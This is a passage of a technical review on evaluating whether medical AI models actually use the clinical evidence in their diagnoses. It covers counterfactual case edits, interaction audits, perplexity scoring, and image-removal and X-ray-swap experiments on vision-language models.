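*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) asked the model to decide which finding matters, unlike the tests described so far. Six models answered 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. For each question, the researchers picked another answer option and told the model to rewrite the case with the smallest realistic change that would make that option correct. The model then answered the rewritten case. An attempt counted as valid if the model's answer changed to the chosen option and the edit was plausible and small.

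In one successful attempt, MedGemma 27B had to change a case so that the correct dose of heparin, an anticoagulant, would be 3,000 units instead of 1,500. It doubled the man's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg, which doubles the dose. In an unsuccessful attempt, GPT-4o mini was given a case of inflamed bowel in which the most specific finding was a granuloma, a small cluster of immune cells. To make a different tissue finding correct, it changed the patient from a man to a woman, and then gave its original answer again.

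Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid, and a model's accuracy was a poor guide to its success:

| Model | Accuracy on the questions | Valid edits |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |

In 57.3% of the failures, the edit left the model's answer unchanged, which is the most interesting result for detecting answers that don't depend on the case. The prompt had asked the model to explain why the change would make the new option correct, yet the model did not choose that option when it read the edited case. In another 26.0% of the failures, the model changed too much, and in 15.5% it stated the target answer instead of changing any clinical facts.

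A failed attempt doesn't show that the model ignored the evidence when it gave its original answer. The researchers always used the first option that differed from the model's answer as the target, and for some questions no small change could make that option correct. A model may also fail because it writes cases poorly. A valid attempt is uncertain evidence too, because the model had to choose the target answer but no clinician checked that it was correct. Automated judges rated the plausibility of the edits, and GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, did most of the judging.

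### Systems that test their own diagnoses

Some developers have built systems that edit the case as part of diagnosis. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a model act as medical specialists. Each can alter a finding in the case and see how much the model's confidence in a diagnosis changes. The specialists use these changes to challenge one another, and a final judge decides. Teachers similarly ask medical students whether they would still make the same diagnosis if a key symptom were absent.

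Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, averaging 39.0% across three sets of cases, 13.2 points more than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. m1, a small model already trained in medical reasoning, gained 2.2 points. Two physicians who co-authored the study found fewer factual errors and better logic in the system's reasoning than in ordinary step-by-step answers.

These results measure accuracy on unaltered cases, so they do not show whether the system would change its diagnosis if the decisive finding changed. The system also depends on the underlying model's medical knowledge. If that model does not associate an old clot with an embolism, removing the clot will barely affect its confidence, and the specialists will conclude that the clot was unimportant.

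Chen and colleagues tested their own system, ECR-Agent, which lists the patient's findings, looks up features that distinguish the candidate diseases, and lowers the score of any disease whose expected findings are missing. On edited cases, with Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, it reduced the bias trap rate from 43.5% to 33.8% and raised robust accuracy from 11.9% to 24.2%. Baseline accuracy also rose, from 40.3% to 69.5%. Better weighing of the evidence could not have produced this baseline gain if the original cases were truly near ties. The system had stored lessons from 853 DDXPlus training cases, so it may have learned regularities of that artificial collection.

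ECR-Agent correctly changed the young man's diagnosis to pulmonary embolism, but its reasoning was partly wrong. Its published evidence summary lists the earlier deep vein thrombosis as ruling out pneumothorax, which it does not. The summary counts the lack of a scan against pneumothorax but not against embolism, which also needs one. It also lists a past pneumothorax, which the edit had removed from the case. Switching to the intended answer therefore does not prove that a model used the new finding properly.

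Two versions of a case are so similar that a standard search returns nearly the same reference passages for both. The system built by Adewuyi and colleagues extracts the clinical details and searches again for any that the first passages do not cover. It reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate on the twins from 25.8% to 20.3%, a difference of about ten pairs.

### What makes an edit valid

An edit should be minimal, so that the evaluator knows which change the model responded to. But the smallest edit also leaves the most evidence for the old diagnosis, so it is harder to be sure that the right answer has changed. One way to meet both needs is to use a nearly conclusive finding. In the young man's case, one sentence reporting a scan that shows a clot in the lung and no collapsed lung would settle the diagnosis.

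When an edit changes one of the weaker findings needed to estimate a model's evidence weight, physicians should diagnose the edited case without seeing its twin or the intended answer. The evaluator should keep only the pairs on which the physicians agree. Agreement among language models is a poor substitute, especially when the same models will take the test.

The edited case must also make medical sense. In a second test, Purkayastha and colleagues added a sentence about the patient's race and sex to each question. One version introduced a 45-year-old white man and then described a 25-year-old woman with double vision. If the model's answer changes after such an edit, the contradiction may be the cause. To avoid a subtler conflict, an edit that adds a recent clot may also need to add an anticoagulant, since a patient with a recent clot would normally take one.

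Finally, every edit needs a control edit that should not change the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. This alone is not evidence of bias, because rewording a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, a statistically indistinguishable share. When Yang and colleagues added such controls to an earlier study of how patients' sex and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

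A good control changes about as much text as the real edit. Yang and colleagues had a model paraphrase each question while altering nearly the same proportion of its words. They also recommend comparing probabilities, because an edit can have a real effect, such as lowering confidence from 95% to 85%, without changing the answer. In a diagnostic test, the evaluator should record the probabilities of both the correct diagnosis and the competing one. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* found that editing skin findings often affected the competing diagnosis more.

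For the young man, one control could replace "pneumothorax" in his history with "collapsed lung", and another could replace a harmless detail elsewhere in the record. MedEinst has no such controls, so we don't know how many of GPT-5's changed answers were responses to the new finding. GPT-5 changed its diagnosis in 48% of the pairs where it had diagnosed the original case correctly. If rewording alone would have changed 14% of those diagnoses, a substantial part of the 48% would be noise. Small changes in wording are most likely to change the answer when diagnoses are nearly tied.

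## Measuring how much each finding moves the diagnosis

An evidence swap changes a finding that the evaluator chose in advance, so it reveals little about the rest of the case. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (July 2026), Liao, Deng and Ren measured the effects of several findings in each case, separately and in combination.

### Scoring every combination of findings

The researchers split each case into short findings, such as "no recent travel", and selected six or eight to test. They showed the model every combination of these, from none to all, with the same lettered list of candidate diagnoses. The model had to answer with one letter, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter.

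They used these probabilities to calculate a *margin*, the log probability of a diagnosis minus that of its closest rival. A margin of 2.3 means the model assigns the diagnosis about ten times the probability of its rival. If there are only two candidates, the margin equals the log posterior odds in Bayes' rule. The margin with no findings shown is then the model's starting point, and the change when a finding appears is the weight the model gives that finding.

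In the earlier example, disease A is ten times as common as disease B, and a finding is 30 times as probable under B as under A. The margin for B should start at −2.3 and rise by 3.4 to 1.1. A model whose margin rises by only 1.7 has an evidence weight, w_e, of 0.5. If the margin stays at −2.3, the finding had no effect, even if the model's rationale discusses it at length.

Two findings may have a different effect together than their separate effects would suggest. The *interaction* measures the difference:

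v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none)

Here v is the margin with the findings in brackets shown. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that findings a and b are each six times as probable under B. Either one alone should raise the margin for B from −2.3 to −0.5, but their joint effect depends on how they are related:

| Relation between the findings | Neither | Only a | Only b | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
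| Independent within each disease | −2.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Always occur together | −2.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.8 |

The negative interaction in the second row is correct, and a model with an interaction of 0 there would count the same evidence twice. For three findings, a longer formula also subtracts the effects of each pair.

### Why a finding can help one diagnosis and hurt another

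Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) applied it to language models that judge legal cases. In one case, a model correctly judged that a man called Andy had committed assault, but part of its score came from the phrases "with a shovel" and "death", which described another man's actions. Legal experts and volunteers could mark such phrases as evidence that should not count against Andy.

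Such fixed labels seldom suit medical findings, because a finding's role depends on the diagnosis. A likelihood ratio compares two diagnoses, so evidence for pneumonia should lower the margin for asthma. A rash can support lupus but has no clear bearing on an inguinal hernia, a bulge of tissue in the groin. Liao and colleagues therefore classified each finding by its role for a particular diagnosis. A finding could support the diagnosis, support a rival, report that something was absent, describe the patient's background or risk, or have no clear connection. Their rules mainly flagged interactions in which absent or unrelated findings raised the margin.

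A model that weighs every finding correctly can still produce odd interactions when there are three or more candidate diagnoses, because the closest rival may change. Suppose a diagnosis and its two rivals start with equal log scores, finding a adds 2 to one rival's score, and finding b adds 2 to the other's. The diagnosis's margin over its closest rival falls to −2 with either finding alone or with both. The interaction is −2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 2, so two findings that each count against the diagnosis appear to support it jointly. An interaction score therefore needs a clinical interpretation before anyone calls it an error.

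### What the audit found

The audit covered five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It used 500 cases from DDXPlus, the collection MedEinst is built from, and 200 each from CupCase and MedCase, which use case reports. Accuracy on DDXPlus ranged from 54.6% to 74.0%.

Most of the interactions looked clinically plausible. Findings that competed with or cancelled one another accounted for 46% to 52% of total interaction strength on the three datasets, and findings that plausibly supported the correct diagnosis accounted for most of the rest. Suspicious uses of absent findings made up only 1.2% to 3.0% on DDXPlus, depending on the model.

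Five senior medical reviewers then judged 130 strong interactions from DDXPlus without knowing which model had produced them or how the rules had classified them. They considered 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid ones were among the 20 that the rules had flagged for misusing absent findings. In some of them, "no recent travel" helped raise the margin for an asthma attack, allergic sinusitis or the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome.

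These figures don't show how common invalid interactions are, because the researchers deliberately included many suspicious ones. The rules also miss some invalid interactions. In a separate sample of 100 strong interactions that they had not prioritized, about 10% were invalid.

Larger combinations revealed more of the 11 invalid interactions:

| Findings considered together | Prompts per case | Share of interaction strength | Invalid interactions found |
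|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 18.0% | 0 of 11 |
| Up to two | 37 | 45.6% | 4 of 11 |
| Up to three | 93 | 100% | 11 of 11 |

The last row had to be complete, because the reviewers saw only interactions that the three-finding search had produced. The first row is also partly true by definition, since a test of single findings cannot detect an interaction between two. The table still shows that an evaluator who tests findings separately can miss a fault that appears only when the findings occur together.

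An invalid interaction may not change the final diagnosis. Removing or rewriting "no recent travel" caused a marked change in only 11.6% of correctly diagnosed cases in which it had seemed influential, compared with 5.6% of cases in which it had not seemed influential. In a hernia case, removing the skin findings raised the margin for hernia by 2.25 but did not change its rank.

Naming a disease in the family history had a much larger effect. Liao and colleagues removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease in which muscles tire quickly, from a case. The margin for that diagnosis fell by 9.50 in Qwen2.5-7B and by 6.13 in BioMistral-7B. Qwen still ranked it first, but BioMistral did not.

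Family history is relevant here, but a change of 9.5 corresponds to a factor of about 13,000. To justify it, an affected relative would have to be that many times as common among patients with myasthenia gravis as among patients with the rival disease. The margins are not calibrated probabilities, so we shouldn't take this factor literally. Still, the model may largely have matched the disease's name in the history to the same name among the options. An evaluator could test this by describing the relative's illness without naming it.

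Background and history produced unusually strong interactions, averaging 4.55 compared with 2.29 for findings that supported the diagnosis. The reviewers judged 18 of the 20 interactions they saw to be valid. But they had no likelihood ratios for comparison, so their approval doesn't show that the effects were the right size.

An evaluator could use the audit's margins to measure reliance on base rates, although the audit was not designed for that. In the DDXPlus cases, the patient's age and sex and the findings not selected for testing stayed in the prompt, so the margin with "none" of the findings was not a pure prior. An evaluator who wants a pure prior has to remove the other findings too.

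The evaluator can then calculate what share of the margin remains without the evidence, as *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) does for medical images. If the margin for a common disease is 4.0 with the full case and 3.6 without any findings, 90% of it remains. The model would have given the same answer without the findings, but that answer is a mistake only if the findings strongly favoured another disease.

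### Removing one thing at a time

The simplest alternative is to remove findings from the full case one at a time. Ahmed (2026), in *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, tried this on four short patient descriptions with a model that assigns probabilities to 24 diseases. In one description, removing the phrase "dry silvery scales peeling off" reduced the probability of psoriasis from above 99.99% to 0.12%, and the model switched to impetigo, a skin infection. Removing any other phrase changed the probability of psoriasis by less than 0.001 percentage points.

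That looks like sound use of a distinctive sign, but probabilities near 100% can hide large changes. A fall from 99.9999% to 99.999% is less than 0.001 percentage points, yet it divides the odds by ten. The margin would show this change. Removing a finding can also miss evidence that the model uses. If either of two findings is enough to support the diagnosis, removing only one has little effect.

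*EarlyDx* (2026) removed whole categories of evidence from the records of 2,000 emergency visits and measured the effect on the model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false diagnoses. Without radiology reports, the score fell by 0.37 for fractures and 0.22 for pneumonia. Without laboratory results, it fell by 0.16 for acute kidney injury. These drops show that the model used each kind of evidence for the diseases where it matters clinically. But they are averages, so they cannot show whether the model used a particular patient's X-ray.

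### How predictable the diagnosis is

*Conditional perplexity* requires only one calculation for each candidate diagnosis. It measures how predictable the words of the diagnosis are to a language model that has just read the case. For a diagnosis of N tokens, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the N tokens, given the case)

*Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa et al., 2026) used the perplexity of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score diagnoses that three older chatbots had proposed for 392 published cases. A perplexity of 40 means the model was about as uncertain over each token as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely ones. The median perplexity was 43.3 for correct diagnoses and 133.3 for incorrect ones.

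The scores of correct and incorrect diagnoses overlapped considerably. A randomly chosen correct diagnosis scored better than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 67% of the time. The correct diagnosis scored better than every incorrect one in only about a quarter of the lists that contained a correct diagnosis.

A diagnosis can have a low perplexity simply because its name is common. Suppose a model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 1% without the case and 2% after reading it, and gives "pheochromocytoma" 0.001% without the case and 0.5% after reading it. If each name is a single token, their perplexities after the model reads the case are 50 and 200. Pneumonia therefore seems better supported, even though the case only doubled its probability and multiplied that of pheochromocytoma by 500.

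To measure how much the case affects a diagnosis's score, the evaluator must subtract the diagnosis's log probability without the case from its log probability with the case. Hirosawa and colleagues did not do this, although they adjusted for the length of the names and for how common their words were among the candidates. They recommend the subtraction for future work, along with scoring each diagnosis against another patient's case. They also computed the scores with Qwen rather than with the chatbots, so the scores can't show what the chatbots' diagnoses depended on.

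*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) had introduced a similar correction for multiple-choice questions, which divides the probability of each answer by its probability after a short neutral phrase. As a check, the researchers also ranked the answers by their probability after the neutral phrase alone. On a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters scored 62.2% with only the neutral phrase and 58.5% with the passage and question. An evaluator could not have told from the 62.2% score alone that the model had answered without the passage or the question.

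The correction can also improve diagnosis. Wu, Wang and Rus (2025), in *MIMIC-SR-ICD11*, ranked diagnoses for patients' descriptions of their symptoms. They varied the correction in two models. In both, subtracting each diagnosis's full log probability without the description roughly doubled how often the correct diagnosis appeared near the top of the list.

But a ranking with this correction ignores base rates. By Bayes' rule, the score after subtracting the prior depends only on how probable the case is under each disease, which is equivalent to setting the prior weight, w_p, to 0. In the earlier example where the finding was only four times as probable under B, the corrected score would favour B, although A is the better answer. The correction may have helped Wu and colleagues because the models' priors reflected how often people write a disease's name more than how many patients have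 it. Evaluators should subtract the prior to measure the effect of the evidence, but making a diagnosis still requires a suitable prior.

### Diagnosing by counting words

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, tested how well a program could diagnose patients using only word counts. They took 719 American medical exam questions that asked for the most likely of five diagnoses, and had GPT-4o extract five clinical concepts from each question. The program counted how often each diagnosis appeared in a huge collection of text and how often each concept appeared near it. It then applied Bayes' rule to the counts as if they were counts of patients, assuming the concepts were independent within each disease.

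One question describes a woman with double vision, a drooping eyelid and weakness that worsens with exercise. Multiple sclerosis appears about nine times as often in the text as myasthenia gravis, so the program's prior favours it. But "muscle weakness" appears nearby 29 times per 100 mentions of myasthenia gravis and 1.7 times per 100 mentions of multiple sclerosis, a ratio of about 17. This finding alone outweighs the prior, and the program correctly chose myasthenia gravis.

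The researchers compared the program with language models trained on the same text or a close reproduction of it:

| Source of the counts | Word-count program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 46.7% | 44.1% (OLMo 7B) |
| RedPajama | 44.5% | 47.0% (LLaMA 65B) |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and guessing would score 20%. A score in the mid-40s on these questions is therefore not evidence of clinical reasoning beyond simple associations. Ahmed found a similar weakness in the test of 24 diseases, where simple classifiers based on word frequencies scored 98.75%, higher than the 9-billion-parameter model's 95.42%.

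OLMo and the program were both right on 24.8% of the questions, only slightly more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated, so their similar scores do not show that language models diagnose by counting words. The scores also do not show that the models answered from base rates, because the program uses the findings. Comparing the models with a version of the program that used only the count for each diagnosis would test that better. Both language models are also old and weak by current standards.

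The program treats the clues as independent, which is its main simplification. In one question, a five-year-old girl has early puberty, an ovarian mass and high estrogen, which together point to an estrogen-producing tumour of the ovary, but the program chose congenital adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited hormone disorder. Because the program adds the contributions of the clues, its interaction scores are all zero when comparing any two diagnoses. The audit could therefore distinguish it from a model that combines findings, even if the two had the same accuracy.

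### Cost, access and the order of the options

The number of combinations doubles with every finding. Eight findings require 256 prompts per case, and 20 require more than a million. Limiting the search to combinations of three or fewer reduces the prompts for 20 findings to 1,351, but the evaluator may then miss larger combinations. If the evaluator tests only some of the findings, the results also depend on which ones are selected. When Liao and colleagues selected the findings differently, only about half of the strongest interactions stayed the same, although the overall proportions changed little.

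The audit also needs the probabilities of the answer letters, which many commercial models do not provide. An evaluator can instead ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, but distinguishing a probability of 99% from 99.9% this way takes many repetitions. Even with full access, the margin measures only the model's immediate preference, and a model that reasons at length before answering may use the findings differently.

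The order of the options can matter more than the findings. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) reordered the options in medical exam questions, and Google's MedGemma-4B changed its answer 59.1% of the time on average. Directly reading the model's probabilities for the option letters reduced its bias towards particular positions from 0.137 to 0.013, on a scale where 0 means the model chooses each position as often as that position is correct. For models that return only text, reordering the options is the only workable remedy, according to *GYROval* (2026).

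A model's constant preference for one answer letter cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one margin from another, provided the closest rival stays the same. The starting margin still includes that preference, so an evaluator who wants to know the model's prior should average the starting margin over several orders of the answer options.

### Hiding a finding and denying it

Deleting "no fever" from a case withholds information, while replacing it with "fever" gives different information. Suppose fever occurs in 80% of patients with one disease and 40% of those with another. The presence of fever doubles the odds of the first disease. Its absence divides them by three, because 20% of patients with the first disease have no fever, compared with 60% of those with the second. If the case does not mention fever, the odds should not change.

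A model may instead take the omission to mean that the patient has no fever. Its odds when the finding is hidden are then too low by a factor of three. The audit will find that fever multiplies the odds by six instead of two, and "no fever" will seem to have no effect. The model's assumption may be sensible, because doctors often leave normal findings out of their notes.

*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) found that models used to check X-ray reports disagree about whether an unmentioned finding counts as absent. Models are also poor at noticing missing text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models detected insertions far better than deletions, but did better when placeholders marked the missing text.

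Deleting part of a text can even reduce accuracy more than deleting all of it. Sadanandan and Behzadan asked MedGemma-4B questions about medical research and gave it all, half or none of the relevant abstract. Its accuracy was 45.8% with the whole abstract, 34.5% with none of it, 44.5% with one half and 13.8% with the other half.

Liao and colleagues repeated part of their audit, replacing each hidden finding with "not specified" instead of deleting it. The number of suspicious interactions per case fell from 1.38 to 0.15 in BioMistral but only from 2.38 to 2.17 in Qwen. Much of BioMistral's apparent misuse of evidence was therefore a reaction to the deletion. When the researchers kept only interactions that persisted after this change and after changes in wording and option order, the share that reviewers confirmed as invalid rose from 55% to 80%.

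## Experiments that remove or exchange a medical image

An evaluator can remove a medical image, or replace it with one that supports a different answer, while keeping the question the same. Removal is like hiding a finding in a written case, and replacement is an evidence swap. Researchers have tried both on vision-language models, which accept images together with text. Removal is simpler, but its results are harder to interpret.

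### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models without attaching any images. One question was what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered more than 60% of the questions on average as if they had seen the image, without expressing doubt. Gemini 3 Pro described a bright area in the left half of a brain and diagnosed a stroke. When the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models did this for between 90% and 100% of the questions.

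These invented images give a rough view of a model's prior, because the model has no case evidence. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing image, 200 times each. It named diseases more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis, and heart attack and melanoma were among its most frequent answers. These answers match the base rates poorly, since most moles that people photograph are harmless.

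Models also did well on established benchmarks without the images. Asadi and colleagues divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the *mirage score*. Across four models and six benchmarks, the average was 70% to 80%.

The mirage score does not correct for guessing. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, a model that answers 75% correctly with the images would have a mirage score of 67% if it guessed at random without them. Guessing explains less on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical exam questions with five options, where GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without images and 65.5% with them. But many of these questions include a written case history, and a doctor could sometimes work out the answer from that alone.

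On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% correctly without images and 69% with them, so the images added 37 points. This result, from counts that Asadi and colleagues give for a later step, contradicts their claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them.

ReXVQA is a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of its questions and answers, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, this model beat every leading vision-language model tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations that referred to the X-rays.

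The text-only model outscored the radiologists, which shows that the wording and answer options contain enough clues for a high score. Its score doesn't measure medical skill, because the model was trained on questions in the benchmark's style. The result also doesn't show whether the larger models used those clues.

In *SurgCheck*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) identified one such clue, the name of the instrument, in questions about video frames from gallbladder operations. A typical question asks what action "the bipolar" is performing. This instrument seals tissue with an electric current, so its name suggests the usual answer. The researchers replaced the names of instruments and organs with pointers, such as a red box drawn on the image. The five models they had trained on the original questions then lost 3.7 to 8.0 points of accuracy, although the image still showed everything needed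 to answer. When the researchers kept the names and removed the image, accuracy on questions about the action hardly fell.

### Why a model told to guess did worse

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the image out and not telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when the prompt told it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers university subjects, the prompt to guess lowered its accuracy in 23 categories, raised it in five and left it unchanged in two.

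The researchers suggest that the two prompts lead the model to answer in different ways. In their account, a model told that the image is missing reasons cautiously from the question's text, while a model that answers as if it had the image invents one that fits the question, using patterns in the benchmark that it would not use when openly guessing. Gemini 3 Pro's scores without images are consistent with this account, because they rose when the prompt merely named the benchmark.

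This explanation is still a conjecture. The prompt that asked for a guess also asked for a reason, which may have changed the answers by itself, and the comparison included only GPT-5.1. Asadi and colleagues did not examine the model's internal activity, where *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for signs that a model is answering without an image. Whatever the mechanism, a check that asks for guesses can miss questions that the model would answer correctly if the prompt didn't mention the missing image.

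### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean to remove such questions. Every model in the comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. The evaluator drops each question that any model answered correctly, and the models then answer the remaining questions with the images. The table shows the effect on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
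|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 81.0% → 72.8% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 65.9% → 39.1% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 68.8% → 23.2% | 63.5% → 22.1% |

The method dropped about three quarters of the questions, but some of those were dropped by chance. If three models guess at random among five options, at least one of them will be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). With ten models the figure is 89%, so adding models shrinks the benchmark even if none of them can do better than guessing without the images.

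The overlap between the models' correct answers also suggests that luck played a part. If the text of certain questions gave the answer away, all three models should tend to get those questions right. Without images, they answered 44%, 45% and 32% of the MicroVQA questions correctly. If these successes were unrelated, at least one model would have been right on 79% of the questions, which is close to the actual 77%. The models overlapped more on the other two benchmarks, where at least one was right on 74% and 75% of the questions, compared with the 82% and 85% expected if their successes were unrelated.

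The remaining questions may also be harder, even with the image. Without images, GPT-5.1 had failed on all 240 remaining MicroVQA questions and on 346 others that were dropped only because a Gemini model got them right. With images, it answered 15% of the 240 correctly. The published totals imply that it answered at least 43% of the 346 correctly. Since it had failed on both sets without images, the difference must come from the questions. Some may need finer perception, and in others the text may suggest a wrong answer.

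The fall from 61.5% to 15.4% therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of GPT-5.1's apparent skill with microscope images wasn't real. Asadi and colleagues warn against reading the cleaned scores as absolute measures and recommend them only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

A less strict rule reduces the effect of luck. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) drops a question as answerable without its image only if several models, on average, earn at least two thirds of the available score on it. If three models guessed at random among five options, this rule would drop about 10% of the questions instead of 49%. The evaluator could also ask each question several times with the options in a different order. A model that guesses at random has a 0.03% chance of answering correctly all five times if the question is asked five times.

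No cleaning method guarantees that stronger models will need the image. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a similar test in which models saw only the answer options of legal exam questions. After the researchers dropped the questions that one model could guess, that model scored 20.4% on the rest. GPT-5.6, which was not used for the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same questions.

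### Why a fall in accuracy is hard to interpret

Many evaluators skip the cleaning and measure how far accuracy falls without the images. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* by replacing the images in 60 questions from an Italian medical exam with blank placeholders. Accuracy fell by 27.9 points for GPT-4o but by only 8.5 for GPT-5-mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

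Felizzi and colleagues report that GPT-4o's score fell so low largely because the model refused to answer, though they took the large drop as the strongest evidence of real reliance on images. Refusing is the right response to a blank image, but it is weak evidence of how the model treats a real one. A model that checked only whether an image was present, and ignored its content, could show the same drop.

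A small drop is equally ambiguous, because a model that uses both the text and the image can still give the same answer without the image when the text supports it.

The results also depend on what replaces the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked yes-or-no questions about findings on chest X-rays. With no image, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers. When the researchers showed it random noise or a photograph of a cat instead, it answered No to every question about whether a finding was present, so it kept only its correct No answers. Its accuracy then depended on the share of questions whose correct answer was No.

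Lotfinia and colleagues included a simple classifier that receives the X-ray but no text, so it cannot answer from the wording of the question. When the X-rays were replaced with random noise, it still repeated 65.1% of its correct answers, because it answered Yes to most of the noise images and many of the correct answers were Yes. An unchanged answer after the image is removed therefore does not prove that the model ignored the original image.

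Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, compared several replacements across seven models and three benchmarks of yes-or-no questions:

| Image supplied | Accuracy | Average confidence | Answered Yes | Same answer as with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 76.2% | 87.1% | 48.7% | – |
| None | 54.4% | 79.0% | 49.6% | 60.4% |
| Black rectangle | 54.0% | 79.4% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
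| Random medical image | 56.0% | 90.1% | 29.4% | 61.9% |

Two unrelated sets of yes-or-no answers with these proportions of Yes would agree about half the time, so the last column is weaker evidence of persistence than it looks. The confidence figures are more worrying, because the models were slightly more confident about another patient's image than about the right one. That may be reasonable if they were reading the new image, since they could not know it belonged to someone else. The evaluator has to know what the new image shows to find out whether they were reading it.

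### Exchanging one patient's X-ray for another's

Lotfinia and colleagues use that information in their main experiment. Their audit has 2,548 questions, of which 1,852 ask whether a particular finding, such as pneumonia, is present. The other 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray correctly. The eight systems tested are five vision-language models, two systems that receive only the text of the question, and the classifier that receives only the X-ray.

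For each question about a finding, the researchers exchanged the X-ray in two ways. One exchange used another patient's X-ray with the same label, so if the first patient had pneumonia, the second did too. The other used an X-ray with the opposite label. The question stayed the same, so the model could infer the same things from its wording each time.

The audit includes only questions that a system first answered correctly and reports two rates. The *unrelated-image answer rate* (UAR) is the share of these answers that stay the same when the new X-ray has the same label. The *opposite-label flip rate* (OFR) is the share that change when the new X-ray has the opposite label. Both should be high. The rate of persistence is 100 minus the OFR.

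The *swap specificity premium* (SSP) combines them:

SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR)

The part in brackets is the share of answers that change when the label does not. Qwen3-VL-32B had an OFR of 48.4 and a UAR of 74.3, so its SSP is 48.4 − (100 − 74.3) = 22.7. It changed its answer in about 48% of the cases where it should have and about 26% of the cases where it should not have.

A system that reads every X-ray correctly has an SSP of 100. A system that always answers Yes never changes an answer, so its UAR is 100, its OFR is 0 and its SSP is 0. A system that answers by coin toss changes half its answers in either exchange, so its SSP is also 0. Because each question comes with one new X-ray of each label, a fixed bias toward Yes or No cannot raise the SSP.

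| System | Receives | Accuracy | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier (RAD-DINO) | Image only | 72.2% | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 68.8% | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 58.2% | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 65.0% | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 46.6% | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 47.9% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
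| MedGemma-27B | Text only | 55.3% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Text only | 40.7% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier's accuracy was measured only on the questions about findings. Gemma's SSP differs slightly from the value the formula gives because the researchers calculated it only on questions that the model answered in every condition.

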